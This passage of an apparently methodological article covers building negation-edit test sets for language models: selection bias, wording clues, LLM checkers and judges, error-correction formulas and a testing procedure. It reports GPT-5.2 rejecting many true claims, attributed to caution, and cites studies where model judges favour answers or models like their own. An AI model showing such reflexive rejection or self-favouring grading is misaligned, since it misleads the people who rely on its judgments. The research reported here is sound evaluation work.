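A tester can spoil a set of valid edits by selecting from them based on a model's answers. If a model changes its answer on 600 of 1,000 valid edits and the tester keeps only those 600, the model scores 100%. If the tester keeps only the other 400 to make the test harder, the model scores 0%. Similar models will probably get misleading scores too.

This selection can happen inside a generator. For instance, if the classifier that filters AutoCAD's edits resembles the model under test, it removes many of the edits that model would get wrong.

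Checking only a model's failures causes a similar bias. Suppose 600 of 1,000 edits are valid, and the model changes its answer on 70% of the valid edits and 50% of the invalid ones. It appears to succeed 620 times and fail 380 times. A tester who inspects the failures will find and remove 200 invalid edits, but the 200 invalid edits counted as successes will remain. The score becomes $620/800$, or 77.5%, although the correct figure is 70%.

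### Clues in the wording

Machine-written sentences may contain patterns that reveal the answer. One way to detect these patterns is to train a classifier on only part of each item, such as an inference hypothesis without its premise. Gururangan and colleagues did this with human-written sentences in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). If the classifier does well, a model could also do well without using the premise.

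Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that paid workers had received for an inference dataset. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the correct label out of three for 86% to 96% of the machine-written examples, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. In Mistral's sentences, 94% of the appearances of "not" were in contradictions, which made the word a strong clue to the label. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by writing that the people were "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurred more than 10,000 times.

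Checking the labels wouldn't have caught this, because a correctly labeled item can still reveal its label. When Proebsting and Poliak examined 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in the human-written data.

Surface clues don't seem to explain the results of a more recent test of GPT-5.2. *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (Catalán Gris and Gerdes, 2026) paired each of 235 claims from articles on syntax with a false version. For example, one false version replaced "absolutive" with "ergative" in the claim that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the false versions without using words such as "no" or "not", and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Many of the results are contraries rather than contradictories. This is safe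 when the original is true, because its contrary must then be false, but the contrary of a false statement can't be assumed to be true.

Simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones scored between 38% and 51% (guessing would give 50%). This is only weak evidence that the set contains no clues, because the classifiers had just 88 statements for training and testing. The team had also chosen equal numbers of true and false statements with and without negation words, so those words couldn't have helped the classifiers.

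A second set of false statements, made by a rule-based program that negated the original claims, provides better evidence. Nearly all of these statements contained a negation word, and few of the true ones did. Calling every statement with a negation word false would have been right roughly 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right only 70.2% of the time, so it can't have relied much on negation words.

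GPT-5.2's main error was to reject true claims. With the model-drafted falsehoods, it correctly rejected 92.3% of the false statements but also rejected 48% of the true ones. Scoring only the false statements would have hidden this error, even though the model judged both claims correctly in at most 52% of the pairs.

Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute the rejections mainly to caution. When GPT-5.2 judged claims in lists of ten, it accepted 68.5% of the true ones instead of 52.0%, but it also accepted 19.1% of the false ones instead of 7.7%. We would expect this if the model had become more willing to say "true". However, the prompt for the lists also told it to allow for different theoretical frameworks, which may have had the same effect. Some rejections may be defensible, because linguists dispute many such claims and the model couldn't answer "unsure".

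### Can a second model do the checking?

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared how well 15 models checked edits written by five of those models. The edits were meant to change the topic of a news item, the sentiment of a film review or the label of an inference pair. Ninety people judged a sample. The checkers whose judgments came closest to theirs were usually from a different family than the generator and had no extra training on the dataset. Checkers with such training were the best at labeling the original data, but they often did worse on the edits.

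Even the best checkers' estimates of validity differed from human judges' by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the judges assessed only 45 edits for each combination of generator and dataset. The checkers accepted far fewer inference edits than the judges did, but usually more film-review edits, so a correction worked out on one task could make the estimate worse on another.

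Using several checkers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The three models were right 92% of the time on average. If they had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was $\rho = 0.56$, so the effective number of independent judges was

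$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

The checker can also share errors with the model under test, which matters when the checker grades answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

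If we know how often a checker is wrong, we can correct its overall figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula first developed for medical tests. Let $q_1$ be the share of valid edits that the checker accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad ones that it rejects. If it accepts a share $a$ of all the edits, the estimated share of valid edits is

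$$v = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of valid edits ($q_1 = 0.90$) and rejects 70% of bad ones ($q_0 = 0.70$). From 900 valid and 100 bad edits, it accepts $810 + 30 = 840$. The raw acceptance rate of 84% underestimates the share of valid edits, but correcting for the checker's error rates gives $(0.84 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.54/0.60$, or 90%, which is the true share.

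The tester still needs people to find $q_1$ and $q_0$. If they check 200 random edits, the margin of error on the corrected $v$ is about 7 points, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Estimating validity from the people's judgments alone, using the same 200 edits, gives a margin of about 4 points. So this checker doesn't help measure validity, but it works well as a filter, since 96% of the 840 edits it accepts are valid. The tester can then have people check a sample of those. The filter also discards 90 valid edits, and if these are the harder ones, the test becomes easier.

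Ignoring the checker's errors is worse than correcting for them imprecisely. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the hand-checked sample is small, and can be biased when that sample doesn't resemble the test.

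A model can screen for broken grammar, remove unchanged copies and compare short answers. People should judge what share of the edits is valid, and they should check every edit in a small test or one that will rank closely matched models. People should also judge cases where the correct answer depends on an unusual reading of "not", and replies that may refuse both options, because Elkins and Chun found that model judges often recorded such refusals as verdicts.

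### A procedure

1. Generate the edits. Before writing any, decide which answer each edit should produce and why. Use rules where the sentence has a suitable form. Otherwise use a model from a different family than the ones under test, or several models, so that no single style dominates.

2. Check them. Let a program or a second model remove obvious failures, then have people judge a random sample of at least 200 of the rest without seeing any model's answers. Fryer and colleagues let their raters answer "unsure" about an edit's fluency and label, and counted this as a failure. The tester should also compare the original and edited sentences for unintended changes. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, did this for essays edited by GPT-4 Turbo, using measures such as length, vocabulary and the number of errors. They found that correcting the errors left the complexity of the language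 almost unchanged.

3. Add controls that keep the meaning the same. These should come from the same generator and be about as long as the negated versions. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) compares edits that damage a paper's argument with harmless ones, such as a switch to British spelling, to allow for noise. But GPT-4o mini wrote the damaging edits and Phi-4 wrote the harmless ones, so some of the difference could come from the two models' styles. People should check a sample of the controls too.

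4. Test the models. Fix the set of edits first and give every model the same ones, along with the originals and the controls. Train a simple classifier on incomplete items to see whether the wording gives away the answers.

5. Report the uncertainty. Publish the number of edits rejected at each stage, the estimated validity and the model's rate of change on the controls. Give both the raw and the corrected scores, with margins of error that include the uncertainty in the hand-checked sample. If validity varies between "not", "never" and other wordings, correct each score separately. When several edits come from one original sentence, treat them as a group in the calculation, because they aren't independent pieces of evidence.
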